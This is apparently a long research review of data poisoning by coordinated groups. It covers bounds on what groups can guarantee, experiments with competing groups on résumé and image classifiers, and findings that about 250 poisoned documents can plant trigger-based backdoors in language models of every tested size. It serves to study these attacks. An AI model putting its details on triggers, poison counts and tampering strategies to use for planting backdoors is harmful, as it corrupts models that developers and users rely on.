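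For the same recipes, Theorem 3 of *Sync or Sink* guarantees 10 per cent against the rival and 70 per cent with the ally, which is no higher than the group's guarantee on its own. The race gives better answers when the classifier is ideal, but error lowers its guarantee much more. In the earlier bound, ε measures the error in the label probabilities at an input with the signal, so it does not lower the guarantee if nobody else uses the signal. In the race, ε is a share of the whole dataset, so an error of just over 1 per cent removes the guarantee of any 1 per cent group without allies, however rare its signal.

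The theorem is also stricter than necessary when a group's opponents disagree among themselves. If the second group wanted "starter", the word would appear in 100 desserts, 60 starters and 30 main courses. Desserts would lead starters by 40 recipes, but the theorem adds the starters and main courses together, which reduces the lead to 10.

Battiloro and colleagues summarise the effect of agreement using groups of equal size. If the groups all plant the same inputs with the same label, they count as one large group. If they plant different inputs, each has only its own strength, so splitting a movement into five groups leaves each with a fifth of the total. If they plant the same inputs with different labels, no group has a guarantee of success unless ordinary data happen to favour its target.

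### What a group can know in advance

In both statistical frameworks, members estimate how their signal behaves in ordinary data by pooling their own examples from before the change and using them as a sample of everyone else's. The allowance r covers the error from relying on a sample, and it is very large for small groups. For a 1 per cent group with a single planted input, three possible labels and 95 per cent confidence, r is about 0.028 in a dataset of two million examples, nearly three times the group's own weight of 0.010. Because r is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size, the dataset would need more than 15 million examples before such a group could have any guarantee, even if nobody else used its signal.

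Much of this comes from the method of calculation. Both frameworks use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. *Statistical Collusion* acknowledges that this limit can be much wider than necessary for rare events. Suppose none of 20,000 members' original examples contains the signal. A direct calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that the signal's true rate is below about 0.015 per cent, but Hoeffding's inequality, as the theorem applies it, allows for an error of about 1.3 percentage points.

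*Statistical Collusion* concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because a group with the same share of a larger dataset has more members and can make better estimates. When the group is planting a signal, better estimates raise only the success it can guarantee, not its actual success, because members follow the same plan whatever they estimate and the model trains on the same proportions of data. Better estimates can raise actual success when the plan depends on them, as when a group wants the model to stop giving a certain label and has to find the most promising alternative for each input.

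A group has a harder time finding out what other groups are doing. Battiloro and colleagues consider several levels of knowledge. At best, the platform or a trusted third party publishes the total conflict at the inputs a group plans to use. The groups could also compute that total jointly, using a cryptographic method that hides each one's contribution. Groups that suspect they are allies need only compare their signals and labels.

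A group without any of this can assume that all the others oppose it and subtract their entire weight from its own. If it knows that the others together have at most 0.6 per cent of the data, a 1 per cent group still has a lead of 0.004 before the other deductions. If they might have 2 per cent, it can guarantee nothing. This assumption is safe, but it does not account for possible alliances. Several groups that are too small alone but large enough together would each conclude that they had no guarantee.

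Between these extremes, a group might know which plans the others could be following but not which one they chose. Battiloro and colleagues simulated two such groups, each of which averaged the conflict over 15 possible plans. The average was too high when the actual plan conflicted less than most and too low when it conflicted more, so the result was an estimate and no longer a guarantee.

### Success for one group and for all

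A movement of many groups may care about their combined result. Battiloro and colleagues propose two measures of it: the success of the worst-off group, and the average success weighted by group size. The choice of measure matters when groups conflict. If a group with 65 per cent of all members always succeeds and its rival with 35 per cent always fails, the first measure is 0 and the second is 65 per cent.

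In a simulation with 500,000 records, they gave four groups a combined 40 per cent of the data and the same signal, then varied the groups' sizes and target labels across 291,984 combinations. This time they took the plain average of the four guarantees. It was close to zero when groups of similar size wanted different labels and reached 97 per cent when they wanted the same one. When one large group had three very small allies, the average was only 25 per cent. That average is a poor measure of actual success, because all four groups had the same signal and target label and so succeeded at the same rate. It was low because the small groups had too few members to prove their success in advance, although the large group could.

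### Tests on trained classifiers

Battiloro and colleagues also trained classifiers on altered data and compared the results with the guarantees. One dataset held two million simulated records, each with 18 fields and one of four labels. The other held 877,909 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, each with ten fields and a label for whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Two groups together altered 30 per cent of the records, dividing that share between them in five ways. The groups used the same pattern with the same label, the same pattern with different labels, or patterns that partly overlapped.

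In the simulated data with partial overlap, a "narrow" group set 17 of the 18 fields to fixed values. A "broad" group set only 15 of those 17, so its records varied more, and roughly a fifth of them also matched the narrow group's pattern. The table shows selected results for the simulated data. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, and logistic regression adds up a separate score for each field.

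| Group and its share of all data | Guarantee | Trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the other group, 6% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Same pattern, rival label, 19.5% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Same pattern, rival label, 10.5% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow group, 6% (broad group 24%) | none | 100% | 0% |
| Broad group, 6% (narrow group 24%) | none | 79% | 44% |
| Broad group, 15% (narrow group 15%) | 78% | 79% | 69% |

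The first row confirms that allied groups combine their influence. In the fourth, a group with 6 per cent of the data beat one with 24 per cent on every contested record when the classifier was a set of trees. The larger group had spread its data over many different records, placing only about 5 per cent of the total data on the contested ones. A group's influence on an input depends on how much data it places there, and its total size is a poor guide to that amount.

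The same row shows why an empty guarantee does not predict failure. The theorem gave the narrow group no guarantee of success, but the group succeeded completely with one classifier and not at all with the other. *Statistical Collusion* gives an even clearer example, from a simulated platform with a million car reviews. One group's target was already the most common label for every planted input, so the group would have succeeded with no members, yet the bound gave no guarantee until the group was fairly large. For the other labels, the bound required about 10 per cent of users, although just under 5 per cent were enough.

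A positive guarantee can also fail if the classifier breaks the theorem's assumptions. Across the 60 comparisons on the two datasets, results with trees never fell below the guarantee. Results with logistic regression did twice, both times for the broad group in the simulated data, and the last row of the table shows one of these cases. Separating the groups there requires recognising that 17 values occur together, which logistic regression cannot do because it scores each field separately. Battiloro and colleagues had set ε to zero, which assumes an ideal classifier, but this one was far from ideal on the records that mattered.

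### From records to text

All of these tests used records with a fixed list of fields, in which the same input occurs many times. Battiloro and colleagues assume a finite set of possible inputs and leave continuous or high-dimensional data to later work. In principle one can list all possible texts up to some length, but each planted text would then usually appear only once, and no group's lead on it could exceed the allowance for limited data. If applied to whole résumés in this way, the theorem would have given no guarantee to the group in the résumé experiment. That group succeeded because the model learned to respond to the character regardless of the surrounding text. The race does not include this kind of generalisation, which can help a group on texts nobody has planted but can also cause a conflict between two groups whose different signals the model treats as similar.

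## Experiments with several groups on small classifiers

Karan and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in the first experiment with two groups on text, which simulated both groups in the same collection of résumés. At the time, no one had derived bounds for more than one group.

### The set-up

Karan and colleagues reused the task from the single-group résumé experiment, in which DistilBERT learns to match résumés to ten kinds of job. They trained it for five epochs on 20,000 résumés and kept 5,000 for testing. Members of each group inserted their group's character after every 20 words of a résumé and changed its label to the group's target, which was either "software developer" or "web developer".

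The researchers used two pairs of characters. One pair was the curly brackets, { and }, which occur fewer than 30 times in about 25,000 résumés. The other was two obscure characters that no résumé contained. The researchers measured a group's success by inserting its character into all 5,000 test résumés and counting how often the model ranked the target first. They ran each condition ten times.

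The experiments compared each group's success alone with its success when a second group of equal size was also active. The first group's share of the data stayed the same, so the difference in its success is due to the interaction between the groups, not to a smaller share. Some later experiments with several attackers did not keep this share fixed.

### Three pairings

The table shows what happened to the groups' success when both were active.

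| Pairing | Curly brackets | Obscure characters |
|---|---|---|
| Different characters, different targets | Better than alone when the groups were small | Worse than alone |
| Same character, different targets | Worse than alone | Worse than alone |
| Different characters, same target | No noticeable loss | No noticeable loss |

In the worst case, one group's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent when it acted alone to about 25 per cent when a second group was also active.

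When two groups use the same character but want different labels, their success rates cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, because inserting the character into a test résumé produces the same text for both groups and the model ranks only one label first. If each group succeeds almost every time on its own, they must lose about 100 percentage points between them, and the experiment can only show how they divide that loss.

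The bounds do not predict the improvement with the curly brackets, because they treat a group that plants a different signal as neutral at best. The second group's résumés may teach the model to respond to a symbol that recurs every 20 words, which would make the first group's pattern easier to learn. Karan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The benefit was clearest when few people took part. With larger groups, both succeeded almost every time.

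### Two characters that became one

The obscure characters failed because of how text is converted before it reaches the model. A program called a *tokenizer* splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, and the model receives only these numbers. Karan and colleagues found that DistilBERT's tokenizer treated their two obscure characters as identical. This tokenizer replaces anything it does not recognise with a single "unknown" token, so probably neither character is on its list.

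The two groups were therefore planting the same signal with different labels, although the symbols in the résumés looked different to a human reader. Karan and colleagues later suspected in *Sync or Sink* that the signals overlapped. The overlap was in fact complete, so the bound does not guarantee either group any success when the groups are the same size.

The collision also changes how to interpret the success of the two groups that had the same target and used the obscure characters. They amounted to a single group of twice the size, so only the experiment with curly brackets tested whether different signals can coexist.

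Another possible reason the brackets did better, according to Karan and colleagues, is that they occasionally appear in ordinary résumés. Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of the tokenizer, because the two pairs of characters differ in both respects. A test could separate them by using two characters that have separate tokens but are absent from the ordinary résumés. In theory, these should work at least as well as the brackets, since no ordinary résumés containing them would compete with the poisoned ones.

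The researchers also varied the two groups' sizes independently. With the brackets, both groups came close to full success once enough people took part. With the obscure characters, as one group's success rose, the other's fell. At equal sizes, the group that wanted "software developer" did better, and the group that wanted "web developer" needed nearly twice as many members to succeed.

With an ideal learner, a group would win as soon as it had one more member than its rival. The actual model also uses the rest of the résumé, and software developers are about twice as common in this collection as web developers. This probably gave the first group an advantage when the two were evenly matched, although the experiment did not include a run with the targets swapped.

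A group could look for such collisions by running its character through the tokenizer. Anyone can download DistilBERT's tokenizer, but a company may not disclose which model it trains, and the group would also need to know what other groups were planting. Many newer tokenizers break unfamiliar characters into bytes, which makes this kind of collision less likely. But software that cleans text before training can still turn different characters into the same one.

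### A third group

Karan and colleagues then added a third group to two that were already active. When all three wanted the same label, the third group made little difference. In another test, the first two groups used the obscure characters, and one wanted the label "web developer" while the other wanted "software developer". Adding a third group that wanted "web developer" raised the success of the group with the same target and lowered that of the other.

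With three groups, testing one pair at a time can miss the combined effect of two groups on the third. Suppose 100 cooks link "zumble" to desserts, and two other groups of 60 cooks each link it to main courses. With an ideal learner, the first group would lose nothing when tested against either smaller group alone. But together the smaller groups outnumber it by 120 to 100, so its success falls to zero when all three are present.

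Karan and colleagues propose a measure that would detect this by comparing the success of all the other groups with and without a given group. In the example, removing either of the smaller groups would let the first group win again, so both would receive some of the blame. They did not calculate the measure for their three groups, and they leave larger numbers of groups to later work.

### A simpler model and a different kind of data

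The same paper includes a test with a logistic regression model that predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. One group wanted people in craft and repair jobs classified as high earners, and the other wanted executives and managers classified as low earners. Each group's members worked in the occupation it targeted, which made up about an eighth of the data, and they changed only their labels.

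The groups interfered with each other much less than in the résumé experiment, but they also achieved less. Even when everybody in craft and repair took part, the model classified only 10 to 15 per cent of workers in that occupation as high earners, compared with 10 per cent before. An ideal learner would have reached 100 per cent, because every training example with that occupation then had the label the group wanted. The classifier evidently failed to learn the pattern, so the group had little success for a rival group to reduce.

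Karan and colleagues conclude that groups become more effective as models become more complex. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the data and the groups' strategy changed along with the model.

Battiloro and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated records and census data, which allow a closer check on the résumé results. When two groups of unequal size planted the same pattern with different labels, the larger one won completely. When the groups were equal in size, the outcome depended on the classifier and the data. With decision trees on the simulated records, one group won completely, while on the census data the groups finished at 52 and 48 per cent.

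The groups fixed nine of the ten census fields and left only sex free, so their pattern came in two versions. Each group could have succeeded completely on one version, which would split the test population between them, so the even result probably doesn't mean that the model was undecided. In all these cases the two success rates add up to 100 per cent. This supports the explanation that the groups conflict because their signals are identical, but it doesn't test whether two different characters help or hinder each other in text.

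### Several attackers on image classifiers

An earlier study of image classifiers, *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), examined attackers who contribute to the same training set without cooperating. It used handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, two datasets with ten labels each. Each attacker had its own trigger, made of randomly placed and coloured pixels.

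The attackers together supplied 60 per cent of the data, regardless of their number, and each poisoned a fifth of its contribution. A single attacker therefore poisoned 12 per cent of the dataset, while each of ten attackers poisoned 1.2 per cent. The table gives average success rates.

| Number of attackers | Share of the dataset each one poisoned | Success on digits | Success on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
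| 1 | 12% | 96% | 93% |
| 2 | 6% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 9% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 5% | 9% |

Datta and colleagues call the decline linear, but success is closer to inversely proportional to the number of attackers. Two attackers have about half the success of one, and ten have about a tenth. From ten attackers onwards, success is no better than guessing among ten labels. Accuracy on clean digits also fell, from 96 per cent with one attacker to 68 per cent with 100, even though the total amount of poison was the same.

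Datta and colleagues then tested what happened when attackers raised their poison rates. With five attackers at the standard rate of 0.2, none had a success rate above 20 per cent. When one of them doubled its poison rate to 0.4, its success rate rose to 98 per cent on the digits and 53 per cent on the photographs. When all five raised their poison rates to 0.9, none had a success rate above 9 per cent, a result the researchers compare to "mutually assured destruction".

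This result does not show that extra poisoned examples are useless when every attacker adds them, because the poison rate in these experiments controlled more than the share of an attacker's images that were poisoned. It also set the area over which the trigger extended and how densely the trigger filled that area. At a rate of 0.9, the trigger covers most of the picture, so the attackers were replacing much of the training set with coloured noise rather than planting more copies of a small signal.

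Whether the attackers shared a target mattered less than theory would suggest. With two attackers on the photographs, success rates were 48 and 57 per cent when they shared a target, and 33 and 43 per cent when they did not. Even with a shared target, both did much worse than the 94 per cent that each achieved alone. The results also varied widely. Four attackers with the same target and poison rate reached 12 to 14 per cent on the photographs in one set of results, and 45 to 53 per cent in another.

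### Ten triggers that coexist

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took ten triggers from earlier research, ranging from a single altered pixel to a slight warping of the whole image, and treated them as the work of up to ten independent attackers. They added each trigger to a separate random part of the training set. They trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

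When each of the ten triggers was in 500 images, or 1 per cent of the data, and all had the same target, the average success rate was 98.5 per cent. When the targets were random, it was 86 per cent. Li and colleagues appear to have drawn one random label for each trigger, since the model could not have learned to link a trigger to a label that changed at random with every image. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

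They also compared the ten triggers, at 1 per cent each, with single triggers at the full 10 per cent. For one of the classifiers, the average success rates were 97.95 and 97.96 per cent, so each of the ten attackers did about as well, on average, as one with ten times the poison. This comparison covers only triggers that share a target, and the poison rate was high enough for nearly every trigger to succeed almost every time, which would hide a modest amount of interference between them.

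Triggers differed widely in success when each had fewer poisoned images. With ten images per trigger and a shared target, average success fell to 33 per cent, but the strongest trigger reached 90 per cent and the weakest less than 2 per cent. With random targets, the average was 23 per cent. Li and colleagues did not report how each trigger performed alone with ten images, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from competition between triggers and how much from having so few examples.

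The average for random targets also hides a conflict between two triggers, a checkerboard pattern and a slightly altered version of it. With 500 images each, one succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and the other 42 per cent, while the remaining eight triggers all succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time. Both checkerboards had succeeded almost every time when the target was shared.

Those two rates add up to 93 per cent, and their sum is between 90 and 96 per cent in each of the four classifiers. One would expect this if the classifiers could barely tell the two patterns apart and assigned each image to one attacker's target class or the other's. Li and colleagues say only that fixed patterns may be easily influenced by other triggers. A collision like the one between the obscure characters would explain why these two patterns became less effective and the rest did not.

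Triggers can also displace each other when a model learns them one after another, even if they coexist when it learns them together. In another experiment, Li and colleagues continued training the same model and added a new trigger every ten epochs. The single-pixel trigger succeeded 92 per cent of the time at first, but only 41 per cent after they added the second trigger and 2 per cent after the third.

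### When another attacker helps

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of rivals with different targets. The researchers put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 and six into a set of German traffic sign photographs. Every attack had a different target and used as much poison as it would have alone. The classifiers learned all the attacks fairly well and remained accurate on clean images.

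Some attacks worked much better when combined with others. On the traffic signs, a one-pixel trigger in a corner had a success rate of 1 per cent on its own and more than 90 per cent when the other five attacks were present. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack, which placed a small patch in the same corner, trained the classifier to use that part of the image. The two attacks had different target labels, so the patch could not have helped simply by supplying more examples of the same pattern.

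If this explanation is right, a similar effect could account for the improvement with the curly brackets. The model may first have to learn that a corner of an image or a recurring symbol matters, and a second attacker's data can help it learn this. But the similarity between the two signals is harmful if the model cannot then tell them apart. Neither study tested the mechanism directly. One such test would be to move the patch to another corner.

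### Whether the image studies disagree

The three studies have CIFAR-10 in common, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Targets | Share of the dataset each attacker poisoned | Success together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, five attackers | Same | 2.4% | 3–18% |
| Li and colleagues, ten triggers | Same | 1% | 98.5% on average |
| Li and colleagues, ten triggers | Random | 1% | 86% on average |
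| Alex and colleagues, seven attacks | All different | About 1% on average | All fairly high |

Neither the number of attackers nor their targets can explain why the studies disagree. The attackers in the 2021 study each had more poison than those in the later studies, and they shared a target, yet they failed. The most obvious remaining difference is the triggers. Li and colleagues and Alex and colleagues used various established designs, many of which work with very little data. The random pixel patterns in the 2021 study seem to have been much harder to learn, since a single attacker who poisoned 12 per cent of the dataset still fell short of complete success on the photographs.

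A weak trigger could lose most of its effect when its share of the data falls from 12 to 2.4 per cent, even if nobody else is attacking. The escalation results fit this explanation. With all four rivals still present, one attacker recovered almost complete success on the digits by strengthening its trigger and poisoning more images. Training a model with only one attacker, at a fifth of the usual share, would show how much of the loss came from rivals, but Datta and colleagues report no such test.

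*Infighting in the Dark* (2024) reports that uncoordinated attackers in federated learning interfered with each other, both when they used the same method and when three of them used different ones. It cites an earlier study that observed the same problem. These attackers can influence the model repeatedly during training, whereas the groups in the résumé experiment contributed their data once. The conflict may therefore be more like a new trigger displacing an earlier one than like groups competing within a single dataset.

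## Errors and differences within a group

In the experiments described so far, every simulated member carried out the plan perfectly, but real members would make mistakes. Someone who has to insert a symbol after every 20 words might pick the wrong symbol or lose count, and people who agree to give romantic comedies five stars may disagree about which films are romantic comedies. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes fans who organise to steer platforms' recommendations. Karan and colleagues note in *Sync or Sink* that what these fans can do depends on their devices, and that the detailed instructions they give each other leave room for misunderstanding.

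### Members who get the plan wrong

Karan and colleagues call such deviations *coordination noise* and measured their effect on the résumé classifier. They trained DistilBERT on 20,000 résumés, as in the experiment with two groups, and ran each condition 15 times. The plan was for members to insert an opening curly bracket after every 20 words of a résumé and, if they could also change labels, to relabel it "software developer". A random share of the group, up to half, deviated from the plan in one of four ways.

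| Name in the paper | What the deviating members did |
|---|---|
| Random-Subset | Used one of four wrong characters ("!", "?", a full stop or an obscure symbol) every 20 words |
| Random-Full | Used any single character on the tokenizer's list every 20 words |
| Displaced-Original | Put the bracket in 5 to 30 random places |
| Displaced-Full | Put random characters in random places |

In the paper's theory, r is the share of members who follow the plan, but in its experiments r is the share who deviate. Here, *noise rate* means the share who deviate, so at a noise rate of 40 per cent, 60 per cent of the group follow the plan. The researchers measured success on test résumés that all contained the correct signal, whatever the deviating members had done.

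In one set of experiments, the deviating members made mistakes only in the text and still used the target label. Their errors mattered mainly in small groups, and with enough members, all four kinds of noisy group did about as well as a group that made no mistakes. In small groups, putting the right character in the wrong places reduced success less than putting a wrong character in the right places. This fits Hardt and colleagues' earlier finding that the spacing of the signal makes little difference. Success was also lower when members picked their wrong characters from the tokenizer's whole list rather than from only four.

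Success fell much more when deviating members gave their résumé a random label as well as using one of the four wrong characters. For a group with 0.5 per cent of the training set, or 100 résumés, it fell from nearly 100 per cent without noise to below 60 per cent at high noise rates. Even a group with 1 per cent was somewhat less successful when many members deviated. When only the text was wrong, success fell little for groups with 0.5 per cent or more.

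A larger group can therefore do worse than a smaller one. With errors in both text and label, a group of 0.25 per cent with a noise rate of 10 per cent did better than a group of 0.5 per cent with a noise rate of 40 per cent. On average, the smaller group had 45 correct résumés and 5 faulty ones, while the larger had 60 correct and 40 faulty. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, so its faulty ones apparently did harm. The group would probably have done better if those 40 members had submitted their usual résumés instead.

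Theorem 3 of the paper does not explain this harm. None of the four wrong characters is a curly bracket, so the faulty résumés do not overlap with the group's signal. The model probably learned in part to respond to any symbol that recurs every 20 words, as may also have happened with the two groups that used curly brackets. Faulty résumés with the target label would then strengthen the link between this pattern and the target, while those with random labels would weaken it. That would also explain why errors in the text alone did so little harm. Karan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

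They also did not test members who use the correct signal with a wrong label, as an infiltrator would. Suppose 60 members follow the plan and 40 plant the correct bracket with other labels. If the 40 choose their labels evenly at random, no rival label gains on the target, and the theorem's guarantee does not fall because of them. If all 40 choose the same rival label, the guarantee falls from 100 per cent to 33 per cent, assuming an ideal learner and no competition from ordinary data. An ideal learner would still pick the target, by 60 résumés to 40, but the group would have much less room for further errors. A badly worded instruction could have the same effect as organised infiltrators, because everyone who misread it would make the same mistake. Karan and colleagues chose each deviating member independently and left linked or deliberate errors to later work.

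The effect of noise also depended on how common the target label was. Karan and colleagues compared "software developer", a common label, with "database administrator", a rare one. When members could change labels, groups of 0.25 per cent or more lost less to noise if they targeted the rare label, which the researchers call counterintuitive. Groups whose members could change only text lost more if they targeted the rare label. The researchers suggest this is because a text-only group cannot add examples of its target label. If that label is rare, the group has few résumés to work with, and each error reduces that number by one.

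### Members with similar or different tastes

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that small groups of similar people overcome the obstacles to collective action more easily. In their paper on two collectives, Karan and colleagues tested whether similarity also helps a group influence a film recommender. They used MovieLens 100k, a public collection of 100,000 ratings, from one to five, by 943 users.

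The recommender used *matrix factorisation*, which represents each user and each film by a list of numbers called a vector. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds the results. Training adjusts the vectors to fit the known ratings, so users with similar tastes tend to have similar vectors. The researchers used these vectors to sort the users into ten clusters.

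They then formed groups of 10, 20 or 50 users, about 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the total. Each member came from one chosen cluster with a fixed probability, and otherwise from one of the other nine. At a probability of 0.1 the group was a mixture of all tastes, and at 1 everyone came from the same cluster. The ten films the members together rated highest became the group's targets. *Promoters* gave all of these films a five, and *demoters* gave them all a one.

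These groups had no signal, because they wanted to change the recommendations for everybody. The researchers counted the users who had the targeted films in their top ten recommendations, and divided this by the count when there was no group. Promoters want this ratio above 1, and demoters want it below 1. The researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times.

For groups that acted alone, size mattered much more than similarity. Similarity made almost no difference to promoters, but demoters tended to do worse when they all came from one cluster than when their tastes varied more. Size still mattered more when the researchers changed how they formed the clusters. In their separate test with census data and logistic regression, similarity had no effect.

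This is consistent with Ostrom, who studied whether people manage to act together. Simulated members always follow the plan, however little they have in common. Similarity could still help a real group by lowering its noise rate, if similar people understand instructions in the same way.

Karan and colleagues next let two groups of equal size act at once, built around the two clusters whose tastes were furthest apart. They measured the interaction effect by subtracting the ratio a group achieved alone from its ratio when the other group was also active. Suppose a film is normally in the top ten for 10 per cent of users, and promoters raise this to 15 per cent when acting alone but only to 12 per cent when demoters are also active. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the interaction effect is −0.3.

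Two groups of promoters helped each other, as did two groups of demoters. Promoters and demoters hindered each other, even though their tastes were as far apart as the data allowed. One possible explanation is that, as the recommender learns, a change to a user's rating for one film changes that user's vector, which affects the vectors of all the other films the user has rated, and so the recommendations for people in neither group. Another is that the groups shared some targets, since each targeted its own favourites and a widely loved film could be a favourite of both.

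Demotion seemed easier than promotion. Karan and colleagues suggest that this is because a recommender ranks far more than ten films, so it takes less to push a film out of the top ten than to get one in. The choice of targets probably contributed too. The demoters gave a rating of one to films they had liked, which is a large change, while many promoters must already have rated their favourites close to five.

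### Members who control only part of their data

Some contributors can alter only part of the data they submit, and others may leave most of it unchanged to avoid suspicion. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) models this situation. In the model, m data providers take turns submitting training examples, each drawing from its own distribution. Before training starts, an adversary takes control of k of the providers. Each time one of them submits an example, the adversary can change that example's distribution by at most p in total variation distance. For instance, the adversary could replace a random fraction p of the provider's examples. (This p is unrelated to the minimum label probability in the earlier bounds.) The adversary may be one person who has taken over k accounts, or k people who coordinate perfectly.

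The main theorem appears in its correct form in the later conference version, *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Let B be anything the adversary wants to be true of the trained model, such as that it misclassifies one particular recipe. Let μ be the probability that B would come about without an attack, through chance in the training data. Some attack then raises this probability to at least

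μ^(1 − pk/m)

minus an error that the adversary can make as small as it likes by computing for longer. The 2018 version promised a larger increase, of (pk/m)(1 − μ), but the proof used an inequality the wrong way round.

Suppose μ is 1 per cent. If an adversary has full control of half the providers, pk/m is 0.5 and the probability of B rises to 10 per cent. If the adversary can change only a fifth of what those providers submit, pk/m is 0.1 and the probability rises to about 1.6 per cent. Full control of a tenth of the providers gives the same result, since the bound depends only on the product of k and p. If 20 of the cooking site's 2,000 cooks each alter half of their recipes, the guaranteed rise is from 1 per cent to 1.02 per cent.

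The attack behind the theorem works by trial and error. On a controlled provider's turn, the adversary draws a possible example, simulates the rest of the training data and works out what model would result. If B is true of that model, the adversary submits the example. Otherwise, it starts again. An adversary that did this on every turn would produce only datasets that lead to B, and each of these would be 1/μ times as likely as without the attack.

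The gain is smaller when the adversary controls only some turns. Suppose the adversary picks its k providers at random and tampers with each of their turns with probability p. It then controls any given turn with probability q = pk/m. For each dataset that leads to B, the geometric mean of the gain over all possible sets of controlled turns is (1/μ)^q. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the probability of B rises to at least μ · (1/μ)^q = μ^(1 − q). This probability is an average over the random choices of providers, so at least one choice must also give B a probability of at least μ^(1 − q).

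The adversary submits only examples that the provider could have produced honestly, and it needs no wrong labels. The theorem therefore holds for every learning algorithm, including those with built-in defences. But such an attack can only make an existing possibility more likely. A model would hardly ever learn by chance that soups with the word "zumble" are desserts, so μ is close to zero and stays there after a small group's attack. A group that invents examples can plant such a rule with far fewer members, but its examples look unusual and a defence might remove them.

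The adversary must also be able to run the learning algorithm and draw samples from every provider's data distribution, including those of the honest providers. It must see either the examples submitted so far or their effect on the shared model, but it does not need the honest providers' actual data. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend these assumptions by comparison with cryptography, which judges a system against an adversary who has all the information that might leak. People who publish web pages know far less than this, and they also lack the computing power. If μ is 1 per cent, choosing just the first example takes about 100 simulated training runs on average.

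The theorem also assumes that the adversary chooses its providers in advance. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) provides mathematical tools for analysing an adversary who decides which sources to corrupt as the data arrive.

In language models, the honest examples that a controlled provider still submits can increase the adversary's influence, although the bound implies that they only reduce it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model fine-tuned only on poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German, the target behaviour. When the researchers added clean lists to the same poisoned ones, a backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more clean lists. A possible explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the behaviour to the task as a whole, and that clean examples teach it that the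 behaviour depends on the trigger.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Someone who alters only some of their own documents might well supply such closely matched clean examples, so partial participation could weaken a group's attack less than the theorem implies.

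## How many poisoned examples a large language model needs

In the résumé experiments, a group that supplied about half a per cent of the training data could control a classifier. Half a per cent of a training set of 260 billion tokens is 1.3 billion tokens, far more than a small group could write and publish. A small group is therefore unlikely to influence a large language model if success depends on the *share* of poisoned data, but has a much better chance if it depends on the *number* of poisoned examples.

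Earlier studies of pretraining gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, so they could not show whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned examples instead. They studied a single source of poison, with no rival group and no members who make mistakes.

### 250 documents at every size

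Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

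The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random tokens after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers could test for this behaviour during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests can be tested only after the model has learned to refuse them, because until then it may answer them even without the trigger.

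The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and an attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

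The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model was not protected by having trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference. The models learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

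The experiment used only three counts of poisoned documents, so it places the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 for every model. The number required could be constant or grow slowly with the size of the training set. For example, the results would fit a requirement that rose from just over 100 documents for the smallest training set to 250 for the largest, which had 43 times as many tokens. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 600 documents. It would take almost 10,000 if the requirement were proportional to the size of the training set. GPT-6 Astra was trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, but it is very different from the models in the experiment, so these estimates are only a rough guide.

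These counts refer to documents that reach the model, so a group would have to publish more than that.

### Ratio, density and order

Making a model write nonsense is a crude goal for an attack, since the model only has to stop writing properly. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried to make a model switch from English to German after the trigger and continue to write sensibly. To save computing, they resumed pretraining from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many points in its training.

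Researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At a lower rate, a model trained on more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples. But models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the poison rate.

The density of poisoned examples mattered more. Training updates the model's parameters once after each *batch* of data, and Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, and that extra poisoned examples within the same batch add little.

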